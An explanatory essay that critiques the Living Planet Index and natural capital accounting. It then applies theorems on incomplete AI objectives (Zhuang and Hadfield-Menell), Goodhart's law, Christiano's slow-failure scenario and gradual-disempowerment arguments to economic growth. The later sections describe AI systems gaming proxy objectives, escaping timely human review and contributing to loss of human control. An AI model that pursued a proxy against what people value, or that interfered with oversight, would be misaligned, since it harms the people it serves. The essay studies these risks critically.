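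The 2024 edition also reported a 73 percent fall, yet half of the populations it tracked were falling, 43 percent were rising and 7 percent were stable, according to Our World in Data's *The 2024 Living Planet Index reports a 73% average decline* (2024). A 73 percent fall in the index does not mean that the world has 73 percent fewer animals, or even that most populations are shrinking.

The index averages rates of change and ignores how many animals each population contains. In its basic form,

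index this year = index last year × 10^(average of log₁₀(N this year / N last year))

where N is the size of a population. Averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean, which is very sensitive to populations that nearly vanish. Suppose there are 100 populations of 10,000 animals each. Ninety-eight are stable, and two fall by 99.99 percent, to a single animal each. The geometric mean is 0.0001^(2/100), or about 0.83, so the index drops by 17 percent although the world has lost only 2 percent of its animals. If 100 animals had survived in each of the two populations, the index would have dropped by 9 percent. Those last 198 animals, out of an original million, account for almost half of the fall.

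Puurtinen, Elo and Kotiaho (2022), in *The Living Planet Index does not measure abundance*, give an example with two populations. One grows from 100 animals to 190 and the other shrinks from 100 to 10. The total is unchanged, but the index falls by 56 percent. They conclude that people who read the index as a count of animals will overestimate the losses.

There is still a good reason to use the geometric mean. If one species doubles in number while another, equally numerous species dies out, the total number of animals stays the same, but few conservationists would call that stable.

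### A few collapses or a general decline

Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020), in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, tested how far the index depends on extreme cases. When they removed the 354 populations that had declined most, 2.4 percent of the 14,700 studied, the average change since 1970 went from a fall of more than 50 percent to a slight rise.

They then built a statistical model that separates extreme trends from typical ones. About 1 percent of populations were in extreme decline and 0.4 percent in extreme growth. Taken together, the remaining 98.6 percent had no trend, though declines were widespread in some groups, such as land birds in the Indo-Pacific.

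In *Emphasizing declining populations in the Living Planet Report* (2022), Murali, de Oliveira Caetano and colleagues objected that removing only the worst cases leaves the best ones to pull up the average. When they removed 1.55 percent of populations from each end of a newer dataset, the decline shrank from 67 percent to 65 percent.

Leung's team replied by simulating 10,000 populations, of which 5 percent collapsed, 2.5 percent boomed and the rest were stable on average. Trimming both ends of the simulated data gave nearly the same results as trimming the real data. The reply is convincing because it shows that Murali's test cannot distinguish a general decline from a small excess of collapses.

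Murali and his co-authors make the stronger point that the database overrepresents populations in protected areas, so unmonitored wildlife may be doing worse.

In *Do not downplay biodiversity loss* (2022), Loreau, Cardinale and colleagues argue that Leung's method could miss slow declines. They cite estimates that Europe lost 20 percent of its birds in 30 years and North America 29 percent in 48 years, both under 1 percent a year. Leung and his co-authors reply that their model has enough data to detect an average decline of 0.2 percent a year if every population shared it. But trends differ among populations, so heavy bird losses on two continents are compatible with a flat global average.

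The choice of weights also changes the result a great deal. Researchers have counted European and North American animals far more thoroughly than tropical ones, so ZSL gives more weight to regions and groups with many species. McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017), in *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, found that this weighting increased the estimated fall between 1970 and 2012 from 20 percent to 58 percent.

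The treatment of zero counts also affects the index. Because zero has no logarithm, ZSL adds 1 percent of a population's average size to every count in a series that contains a zero. Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, point out that zeros are more common at the end of a series than at the start, because researchers rarely begin monitoring a population that is absent. Dropping the zeros reduced the estimated global decline from about 67 to 48 percent.

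McRae, Marconi and colleagues at ZSL reply in *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation* that some zeros are real local extinctions. They also reject the critics' proposal to drop series with fewer than five counts. Dropping these series and removing zeros would discard 79 percent of the land populations from the American tropics but only 18 percent of those from Europe and northern Asia.

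The 73 percent figure therefore deserves little weight as a measure of the decline's size, but other evidence supports that there was a decline. The American and European bird studies, which estimate numbers of individual birds, show losses. The Red List, which grades species by extinction risk and does not use the index, shows rising risk for mammals, birds and amphibians.

Because the data start in 1970, a chart of losses against income would also make rich countries look better at protecting nature than they have been. ČT24's *Za padesát let zmizely tři čtvrtiny volně žijících obratlovců* (2026) reports a fall of about 23 percent in Europe and Central Asia, compared with 95 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean. But Europe had destroyed much of its wildlife long before 1970. For this reason, Mehrabi and Naidoo's *Shifting baselines and biodiversity success stories* cautions against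 treating a stable recent trend as a success.

### Counting nature as wealth

GDP measures what a country produces in a year, not what it has left afterwards. If a country fells its forests and sells the timber, the timber counts towards GDP, but the loss of the forests is not subtracted. Natural capital accounting treats a forest as an asset. Accountants record its size and condition, then estimate the yearly value of what it provides, such as timber and flood protection. They add up that value over future years, giving less weight to distant ones.

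Inclusive wealth extends this to everything that supports future well-being:

wealth = (price × produced capital) + (price × human capital) + (price × natural capital)

Produced capital means roads, machines and buildings, and human capital means people's skills and health. Each price is supposed to reflect how much one more unit would add to well-being, regardless of its market price.

The economist Partha Dasgupta used such estimates in a 2021 review for the British Treasury. Between 1992 and 2014, produced capital per person doubled and human capital per person rose by about 13 percent, while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40 percent. World population grew by about a third, so the total stock of natural capital fell by about 20 percent. Population growth accounted for the rest of the per-person decline.

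Whether people became richer overall depends on the prices. The UN-backed Inclusive Wealth Report of 2018, which supplied the estimates, put produced and natural capital at about a fifth of world wealth each in 2014, and human capital at about three-fifths. Working backwards from those shares gives the following, with total wealth per person in 2014 set to 100:

| | 1992 | 2014 | 1992, nature priced twice as high | 2014, nature priced twice as high |
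|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced capital | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Human capital | 53 | 60 | 53 | 60 |
| Natural capital | 33 | 20 | 67 | 40 |
| Total | 96 | 100 | 130 | 120 |

At the report's prices, wealth per person rose by about 4 percent. If nature is worth twice what the report assumes, wealth per person fell by about 8 percent. The gain disappears if nature's price is about 27 percent higher, and nobody knows these prices that accurately. The estimates of natural capital consist largely of farmland, forests, fish, fuels and minerals, so most wild animals hardly enter them.

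Adding the three kinds of capital together assumes that one can make up for another. Economists call this assumption weak sustainability. Norway is a good example, because it sold oil and put much of the money into a fund for later generations. Strong sustainability holds that some natural capital has no substitute, so a society must preserve it however many machines it builds. Herman Daly's usual example was fishing, where more boats are no use once the fish are gone.

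Weak sustainability seems right for oil, which people value for the energy it provides, but wrong for a stable climate or fertile soil. Prices could in principle reflect this difference by rising steeply as something irreplaceable runs out, but accountants often use fixed prices based on small changes, which are a poor measure of the harm from losing all of it.

### Forests that grew back

Some of these declines later reversed on a large scale. France has roughly twice as much forest as in the early nineteenth century, and trees again cover about three-quarters of Vermont, which farmers had mostly cleared. Coal replaced firewood, crop yields rose, and farmers left poor, hilly land for better fields or city jobs. Better technology expanded what was possible, so people could have both more food and more forest. But the forest mostly returned where nobody could make much money from the land,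 and new woods usually have fewer species than old ones.

Where land is valuable, governments have had to intervene. Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell by about four-fifths between 2004 and 2012, while the country's soy and beef production rose. The government had created reserves and begun using satellites to catch illegal clearing. Clearing later increased, especially under a president who weakened enforcement. His successor restored enforcement, and clearing in 2024 was little more than half its 2022 level. Brazil's income changed far too little to explain these swings.

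Protected areas cover about 17 percent of the world's land, but governments tend to put them on remote or steep ground that few farmers want. Kwaw Andam and colleagues compared protected forest in Costa Rica with similar unprotected land, and estimated that only about 10 percent of the protected forest would have disappeared without protection. A simple comparison of land inside and outside the reserves made them look far more effective.

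Some of the regrowth also depended on clearing elsewhere. Patrick Meyfroidt, Thomas Rudel and Eric Lambin studied seven developing countries whose forests were recovering. The extra land used abroad to supply their net imports of wood equalled 74 percent of the area they had reforested. But these countries were net exporters of farm goods, and counting that trade too reduced the figure to 22 percent, so most of the regrowth was a net gain in area.

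Wildlife can still lose from such an exchange, because a hectare of tropical forest usually holds more species than a hectare in Europe. In 2025 Alex Wiebe and David Wilcove estimated that consumption of imports in 24 rich countries caused about 13 percent of the habitat loss suffered by forest vertebrates worldwide between 2001 and 2015. Critics considered such estimates too high, and a reply in *Nature* (2026) continued the dispute. Even if the original figure is right, most of the loss had other causes, including demand within the tropical countries.

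### Who needed the animals, and who spoke for them

One explanation for wildlife's poor record is that few people with influence defend wild species, and production can do without most of them for a long time. But people may depend on a species without knowing it. In the 1990s Indian farmers began giving their cattle a cheap painkiller, diclofenac, which poisoned the vultures that ate the carcasses. The most common vulture declined by more than 99 percent. Carcasses then rotted in the open, and feral dogs multiplied. Eyal Frank and Anant Sudarshan estimate that the loss of vultures caused about 100,000 extra human deaths a year between 2000 and 2005. India banned the drug for cattle in 2006. Leung and his colleagues separated outliers like this collapse from the rest, and the harm it caused is a reason to study such outliers rather than dismiss them.

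People may fail to protect a natural resource even when they obviously need it. Fishing towns in Newfoundland depended on cod, and their people could vote. But a crew that caught less left fish for other boats, and politicians had strong reasons to keep quotas high. The stock collapsed, and when the government closed the fishery in 1992, about 30,000 people lost their work. Voters' influence probably made things worse, because the people who spoke up wanted more fishing.

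The second half of the explanation fits the recoveries better. Wild tigers increased from about 3,200 in 2010 to 5,700 in 2025, and the green turtle moved from "endangered" to "least concern" after 50 years of work in some 80 countries. Whales began to recover once governments restricted hunting, which Soviet fleets had carried to extremes. Global Times' *73% decline in monitored wild vertebrate populations over 52 years* (2026) reports that China's Yangtze finless porpoises increased from 1,249 in 2022 to 1,426 in 2025. People cared about these animals enough to press for their protection, although none had become much more useful to industry. Most of them are large or appealing, and animals such as frogs and beetles have fewer supporters.

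North American birds are a closer comparison, because they share a continent and its rising income. Between 1970 and 2017, ducks, geese and swans increased by about 56 percent, while grassland birds declined by 53 percent. Since 1934, American duck hunters have had to buy a federal stamp that funds wetlands. WWF-Canada's *The sharpest and starkest picture of wildlife loss yet* (2025) also credits focused conservation for the rise in waterfowl. Geese also thrive on spilled grain, so hunters explain only part of the increase. But grassland birds nest on land that farmers want to plough, and no comparable group pays to keep it unploughed.

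According to Scripps News, the 2026 Living Planet Report puts spending on activities that harm nature at about $7.3 trillion in 2023, and spending to protect or restore it at $220 billion. Some of the harmful spending is public, including subsidies for fuel, farming and fishing, so governments pay for some of the damage their own conservation agencies try to prevent.

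## The theorem about incomplete objectives, and what growth says about it

Some AI researchers expect anything that an objective leaves out to fare as badly as wildlife has. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the reason in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), part of an online debate that followed Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Russell wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that people may hate the result if they care about one of those variables.

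For example, an office manager might tell a program to minimize the heating bill and mention nothing else. The program turns the heating off in January, because warmth costs money and the objective gives it no weight.

GDP is incomplete in the same way. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) lists it as a proxy alongside test scores and citation counts. Health and leisure have both risen over two centuries of growth. If Russell's reasoning applied here, growth should have driven both to a minimum, so either the reasoning is wrong or its assumptions do not hold for growth.

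### Why the omitted goods fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the idea into a set of theorems. They describe the world by a list of attributes, each of which a person values, and imagine a robot that changes the world on that person's behalf. The third column shows how output y and clean air e fit the model:

| Part of the model | Assumption | Output and clean air |
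|---|---|---|
| True utility, U | Rises with every attribute | y + e |
| Constraint, C ≤ 0 | C rises with every attribute, so more of one good leaves less room for the others | y² + e² − 100 ≤ 0 |
| Proxy | Rises with each attribute it names and ignores the rest | y |
| Lower bounds | Each attribute has a minimum | 0 for both |

The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows. According to Theorem 1, if the robot settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy does not include is at its lower bound.

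The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose the robot has settled and some unnamed attribute k is still above its minimum. Because C rises with every attribute, lowering k by a small amount ε makes room under the constraint. The robot can then raise a named attribute j by some amount δ, which raises the proxy. So the robot had not settled, and it can stop only when every unnamed attribute is at its minimum. A society that starts at (8, 6), with a total value of 14, ends at (10, 0), with a total of 10.

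Theorem 1 does not imply that people always end up worse off. In one of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit of x given up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so giving up all of x to maximize the proxy also maximizes true utility.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss must become severe. The first is that for every level of utility u, the set of states with

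C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. In other words, anyone who moves far enough in any direction either breaks the constraint or falls below u. This tends to hold when each further unit of a good brings less benefit or takes up more room. The second condition is that some unnamed attribute can fall low enough. If both hold, pursuing the proxy eventually pushes utility down to u or below, however low u is.

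Neth's main example shows why the second condition matters. Let x be happiness and y beauty, with true utility x + y and the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is happiness alone. If beauty cannot fall below zero, the optimizer stops with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Total utility is then lower than at a starting point of (3, 3) but slightly higher than at (2, 2). If beauty can fall to −10, the optimizer lowers it to −10 to gain another 0.07 units of happiness, and total utility drops to about −5.7.

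Neth concludes that the compactness condition is too weak, because a lower bound may stop the damage early. He also thinks the condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, and a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Both objections matter for GDP. A country cannot have fewer than zero birds, so the unlimited losses of Theorem 2 do not fit most of the goods that GDP omits. Theorem 1 still applies to these goods, and losing all the birds would still be a serious harm.

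### Expansion and complementarity in the model

Growth moves the constraint outward, for example from y² + e² ≤ 100 to y² + e² ≤ 400. This does not protect clean air, because an optimizer on the frontier can exchange any remaining clean air for more output, whatever the size of the constraint. It ends at (10, 0) under the first constraint and at (20, 0) under the second.

People might still be better off. With U = y + e, the total rises from 14 at the start to 20 at (20, 0), because enough output makes up for having no clean air. If U were y × e, both end points would be worth nothing. Expansion therefore helps people who pursue an incomplete proxy only if the goods in the proxy can replace the ones it omits, which is the assumption behind weak sustainability.

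Expansion can also delay the harm. Starting from (8, 6), an optimizer facing the larger constraint can raise output to about 19.1 before it has to give up any air. If the frontier keeps moving outward too fast for the optimizer to catch up, the omitted good may survive for a long time even though nothing protects it.

Complementarity breaks one of the proof's assumptions, that giving up clean air always makes room for more output. In the version of the two-good example where dirty air makes workers ill, cutting clean air from 6 units to 5 lowers society's maximum output from 8 to about 7.2, so the optimizer stops at 6 units. Above 6 units, giving up clean air still makes room for more output. If production stops needing healthy workers, this is true all the way down to zero.

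### Changing the proxy as the world changes

Theorems 1 and 2 concern a proxy that people set once and never revise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell devote the second half of their paper to steering, in which the person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

This is not enough by itself. A robot could destroy a huge amount of an unnamed good to gain a little of a named one, and the person might discover this too late. With such a robot, the best outcome the person can guarantee is no gain, by switching it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up unnamed goods only where this gets it more of the named ones. Soviet irrigation in the Aral basin would not meet this assumption, because it wasted much of its river water.

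The person also has to know which goods to name. They define the sensitivity of an attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is the extra utility from using a little more of the shared room on that attribute. With U = y + e and the constraint y² + e² ≤ 100, the sensitivities are 1/(2y) for output and 1/(2e) for clean air. At (8, 6) they are 1/16 and 1/12. Moving a small amount of room from output to air therefore gains more than it loses, so clean air is the good to name next.

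Theorem 3 generalises this. If the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, then near the current state any efficient gain in the proxy also raises true utility. An efficient robot uses all the resources it takes from the omitted goods to increase the included ones, where those resources add more to true utility. The guarantee holds only near the current state because sensitivities change as the robot changes the state.

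In the example, a robot that pursues clean air alone first raises the total from 14 to about 14.14, at (7.07, 7.07), where the two sensitivities are equal. If nobody intervenes, it continues past that point, and the total falls to 14 at (6, 8) and 10 at (0, 10). If the robot adds half a unit of air between reviews, people can stop it close to the best point. If it adds four units, it reaches (0, 10) before the next review.

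Proposition 4 makes this a condition on speed. If the robot moves at a rate below ε and people review it every δ units of time, it can move at most εδ between reviews. As long as that distance stays within the region where the current proxy is still good, each round of revising the proxy makes people better off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not interfere with people's ability to change the proxy.

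### Pollution law as a case of renaming

Pollution law has often worked like this. American, West German and Chinese governments named one pollutant after another as each became a serious complaint, without first listing everything people value, and firms began to cut each one after ignoring it before. Results were worse for pollutants the law had not yet named, such as heavy metals in China's rivers and later ozone in its cities, so these were the obvious ones to add next.

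A law can bring a good into a firm's objective by taxing damage to it, or it can forbid the damage. Forbidding it resembles another remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider, in which the robot must keep every unnamed attribute at its starting level, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. They doubt that anyone could do this reliably, since it means protecting many things that nobody has listed. A clean air act is easier because it protects one thing that people have already noticed.

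The condition on speed also fits the historical record. A government that acts late on sulphur dioxide can still clean the air, but acting late on carbon dioxide or the loss of a species leaves lasting damage. A review every few decades is too slow to protect the climate and wildlife, even if industry changes gradually.

The model is less realistic about who does the renaming. It assumes one person who sees the whole state of the world and knows what he values. In practice, the people who choose the rule may not be those it harms. The American lead limit, for example, sent used batteries to Mexico.

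Growth therefore does not refute Theorem 1, which assumes that the proxy is fixed, that an optimizer pursues it to the limit, and that the omitted goods are of no use to the optimizer. No whole society has met all three conditions, though the Soviet whaling fleets came close. The history of pollution control looks more like what Theorem 3 and Proposition 4 describe, but it supports them only loosely, because historians cannot measure sensitivities or check whether firms were efficient.

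### Naming every good at once

Including every good in the objective from the start, as some designers of welfare totals have hoped to do, may also fail. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show this for proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. In their example, an AI system that runs a restaurant has an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it may serve as many cheap meals as it can and give up satisfaction altogether.

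How much errors in the weights matter depends on the shape of the frontier. In the two-good example, a proxy that values output twice as highly as clean air, when people value them equally, leads to about 8.9 units of output and 4.5 of clean air. The total is 13.4, not far below the best possible 14.14. A proxy that values output ten times as highly leads to about 9.95 units of output and 1 of clean air, which is little better than leaving clean air out. If the frontier were a straight line along which one unit of output cost one unit of clean air, even a tiny error in the weights would lead to only one of the two goods being produced.

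Cross and colleagues prove that harmful proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Their result still counts against relying on a single index, however many indicators it has. If a government reviews the index's weights when something goes wrong, they can be less accurate at the start.

### Gains that come before the harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give an example in which the proxy helps at first. A website ranks posts, and its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If the site starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), its total value is 16. As the proxy is optimized, the site can pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), where the total is 20, but it ends near (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where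 the total is about 14.1. Anyone who checked only during the first stage would see the proxy and the true value rising together.

The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein thinks this is very widespread. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Sohl-Dickstein proposes a strong version, in which the thing people care about improves for a while and then becomes much worse than if they had done nothing. He bases it on overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. Engineers often deal with overfitting by watching a separate measure and stopping training when it gets worse.

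Even his own evidence shows that the strong version is not a universal law. He fitted three models to the same ten data points. The one with ten adjustable numbers matched the points exactly but behaved wildly away from them. The ones with four and 10,000 adjustable numbers did not behave wildly. Enough extra capacity can sometimes remove the conflict between the proxy and the goal, much as a cheaper clean fuel does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) seems right to caution that the effect of stronger optimization depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

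A mild optimizer may also be safe because it is mild. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study AI systems that pursue a fixed objective about outcomes. Under the conditions they set out, a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and a system whose capability is limited to the right degree produces valuable results. They note that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective have been harmless, and that designers could usually fix the objective.

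Growth's good record is only weak evidence about whether a much stronger optimizer would be safe, because even under these theories, a weak optimizer can do good for a long time. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) goes further and calls for a limit on how strongly general-purpose AI systems optimize. Growth's record cannot show where that limit should be.

### Christiano's slower failure

*What failure looks like* (2019), an online forum essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes how the later stage might look. Christiano doubts that a powerful, malicious system would suddenly defeat humanity. In the first part of his story, machine learning makes people much better at getting "what we can measure", and this leads to a "slow-rolling catastrophe".

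People have always found measurable goals easier to pursue than unmeasurable ones. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises the essay it responds to as arguing that this gap is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. If so, AI systems could pursue measurable goals past the point where those goals still match what people want, and do it faster than companies or ministries ever did. In terms of Proposition 4, the optimizer would move further between reviews.

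The reviews might also get worse. In comments under the essay, Christiano says that an AI system's results could still look fine on video when things have gone badly wrong, and that the facts needed to see the problem would be too complicated for people to understand. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he thinks the most likely dangers arise in a world where very few people understand the most important fields. Nobody could then see the whole state of the world at each review, as the person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does.

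Carl Shulman replied in a comment on the 2019 essay that this halfway state would not last. If people had AI systems that mostly did what they wanted, he argued, they would use them to build better ones and to reverse harms such as social media feeds that maximize clicks. If they could no longer reverse such harms, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that the period might be brief, and said that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe. But in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he argued that once AI systems as a group are much more powerful than people, people will eventually be unable to undo the changes.

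Growth offers some support for both views, since governments have dealt with smoke, which people can see and smell, much better than with carbon dioxide, which they can't.

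## Would growth still serve people if it no longer needed them?

Governments dealt with smoke partly because they depended on the people who breathed it. Sick workers produced less and paid less tax, and in time most workers could vote. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately influence institutions by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human work and judgement to function, so they cannot treat everyone too badly for too long.

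The first reason is steering, and the second is complementarity, which applies to armies, courts and tax offices as well as factories. AI could weaken the first and remove the second, even if no AI system ever seized power or disobeyed its owner.

### An economy that pays fewer people

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and pay has made up about 60 percent for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Most people get most of their spending money from work, so the second figure helps explain the first. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply a customer with coffee in exchange for money she has because someone else wants her work.

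Earlier machines made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved into other jobs. If AI systems could do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, there might be few jobs left to move into. Training an accountant takes years, but a company can copy a software accountant for the price of the computing power and pay no payroll tax on the copy. A firm that kept people in charge might lose its customers to firms that didn't. Students would have less reason to train for work they expected software to take over.

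A few good years for workers would be weak evidence that wages will keep rising, because wages could rise before they fell. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated several scenarios. In one, wages grow at first and collapse shortly before machines can do every task. In another, machines remain unable to do some tasks, and wages fall sharply and later recover.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs while the economy appears to thrive. GDP could rise in both cases, because building a data centre adds to it just as building a hospital does.

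The first kind of loss can turn into the second when something people need is in fixed supply. Suppose output is 100 and all of it goes to people. Output then grows to 2,000, and people receive a tenth of it, or 200, which is twice as much as before. But if people and AI-run businesses all spend a fifth of their income on land, total spending on land rises from 20 to 400. People spend only 40 of that, so they end up with a tenth of the land they had before.

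David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, expects this stage to come late. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he described a possibly long period in which people enjoy cheap services and luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling. In his account, the danger comes once that economy has doubled enough times to make land or energy scarce.

### A government that needs fewer citizens

Most governments tax their citizens' work and recruit them as soldiers, police and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this dependence pushed states to educate people and give them a say. Even a dictator has to consider whether the police will refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

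If most of a government's revenue came from AI companies, and machines did most of the surveillance and policing, it could ignore its citizens with much less risk to itself. Elections might continue, but ministers who relied on AI systems to draft and explain laws would understand less of what they were deciding, and so would the voters judging them.

Governments could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues propose such taxes but point out that people who used to fund the government would then live on its payments, so it would gain power over them just as it stopped needing them. They also suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and building AI delegates to argue for people's interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping people's gradual loss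 of power.

Duvenaud goes further and expects governments to restrict protest. He argues that a state can tolerate roadblocks when most people have to be at work, but perhaps not when 30 or 40 percent of them are free to protest all day. This is speculative, and the same crowds could instead push governments to provide more for people, as when Gulf rulers who feared revolt built clinics and schools.

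### AI income and oil income

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares income from AI with income from oil. Both require a lot of capital, are controlled by a few companies or states, and bring in money without much help from the population. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in taxes and profits, or because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power. Equatorial Guinea's child deaths show what can happen where both reasons are weak.

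They think AI could be worse than oil. An oil state still needs some people to run its wells, ministries and army. It also expects the oil to run out or lose its value, which gives it a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do. AI could replace the officials and soldiers too, and it would not run out.

As a warning sign, they suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil brings in about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's, and mining brings in about a third of the revenue of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Norway and Congo are almost level on this measure, but living conditions in the two countries are very different. The measure can show that a government depends less on its people's work, but it doesn't reliably predict how that government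 will treat them.

Drago and Laine credit Norway's success to the institutions it had before it found oil. They cite a study by the economists Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already highly democratic did not. Oman is harder to explain this way, because it was an autocracy with about the same resource income per head as Equatorial Guinea between 1995 and 2014. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt it would restrain a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. They would rather strengthen democratic institutions in advance and develop AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them.

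*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, adds that governments should pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to. The point about timing is sensible, but the supporting evidence is weaker. The paper claims that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of either country.

### Shares, votes and honest advisers

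The most detailed reply is *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted on the AI Alignment Forum. It argues first that if AI systems earn no wages, the income they produce goes to their owners, who are people. Competition does not require AI systems to hold property, since an investor can let software run her business unchecked and still keep the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could add more of them so quickly that competition might drive those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

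Such a tax might also do less harm than a tax on people's pay, according to *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability for AI agents. A person who keeps less of each extra pound may work less, but an AI system may have no use for leisure. The article adds that people would still vote, choose representatives and regulate AI.

Many people own almost nothing, so income from capital would be distributed very unevenly. The forum notes accept this and predict that wealth and power would become much more concentrated, but they dispute that everyone, including presidents and the heads of AI companies, would lose influence. On this view, a few dozen people would control the leading systems, and truthful AI advisers would warn them, so they would have strong reasons to agree on limits before they lost control. The notes put the chance of everyone losing influence, if AI systems do what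 people intend, at roughly a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a good objection to the paper's broadest claim, but it gives little reason to expect that people outside that small group would keep their influence.

A rejoinder, *Also very rough response*, sums up the economic reply as "everyone owns index funds" and "state taxes AIs", and objects that owning a share of the whole economy is difficult. An ordinary index fund holds companies listed on a stock exchange, so it would miss growth in companies that never sell shares to the public. *Also very rough response* adds that people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its developer wanted.

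People can hand over decisions without losing control of them. The forum notes argue that well-aligned AI could be more competent and less selfish than the people now in charge, and that an AI system representing each citizen's political interests could fix many of the problems with oversight. Voters might then direct government better than they do today. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes delegation from loss of control, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. An investor who can't dismiss her fund manager has lost control of her money, even if it is still growing.

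Other critics see nothing new in the trend, since citizens have long struggled to control large companies and bureaucracies. Even a clear majority may fail to get one company to switch off one data centre. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people have always staffed those organisations, which limited how badly the organisations could treat people in general.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes the forces that would speed up the loss but leaves out those that would resist it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The professionals AI may displace could organise better than either group. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths, because the European Union protects workers more than the United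 States does, and China's government controls companies more tightly.

Resistance seems likely, though Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the early revolts were often short-lived. Strikes have worked better, but they work because the employer needs the strikers. Full automation would take that power away, leaving people with votes, property and the threat of disorder.

### What each side can claim from history

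Kulveit and colleagues can draw on many historical cases in which rulers or employers looked after people because those people were useful. Marathon Oil fought malaria on the island where it had staff, and autocrats built schools to produce soldiers and obedient subjects. Drago and Laine give an example from the Bronze Age, when bronze was so scarce that only a small elite, fighting from chariots, could use it in war, and power was concentrated in that elite. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population. Large infantry armies replaced the charioteers, and economic inequality fell.

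Duvenaud uses the English aristocracy to show that owners can lose out too. Aristocrats held the land and the political connections before the industrial revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. But many landowners profited from coal and growing towns, and farm rents held up until cheap American grain arrived in the 1870s, which weakens the example. The law protected landowners' property for about a century after they stopped leading the economy, and those who overtook them were also human. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" in which humans fail to keep even a small income from what they own.

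The other side can point to people who gained without becoming more useful. Health spending shifted in favour of poor voters after Brazil introduced voting machines, though the machines did not make those voters more productive. The Gulf states treat citizens better than migrant workers, which suggests that citizenship can matter more than usefulness. Retired people in rich countries are perhaps the best example. Few employers need them, yet they live on pensions and savings that the law protects, and politicians hesitate to cut their benefits.

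But these groups all lived among other people whose work the economy needed. Workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to retire, and the Gulf states import the labour that their citizens don't supply. The examples show that votes and legal rights can protect part of a population, but not whether they could protect all of it.

### Jobs, electricity and steering in 2025 and 2026

No country yet has an economy that can do without its people. In the United States, labour's share of output in businesses outside farming was about 54 percent in late 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Most of the decline came after 2000 and before chatbots, so AI cannot explain much of it. The 60 percent figure that Kulveit and colleagues use covers more of the economy, so the difference between the two figures does not show a decline over time.

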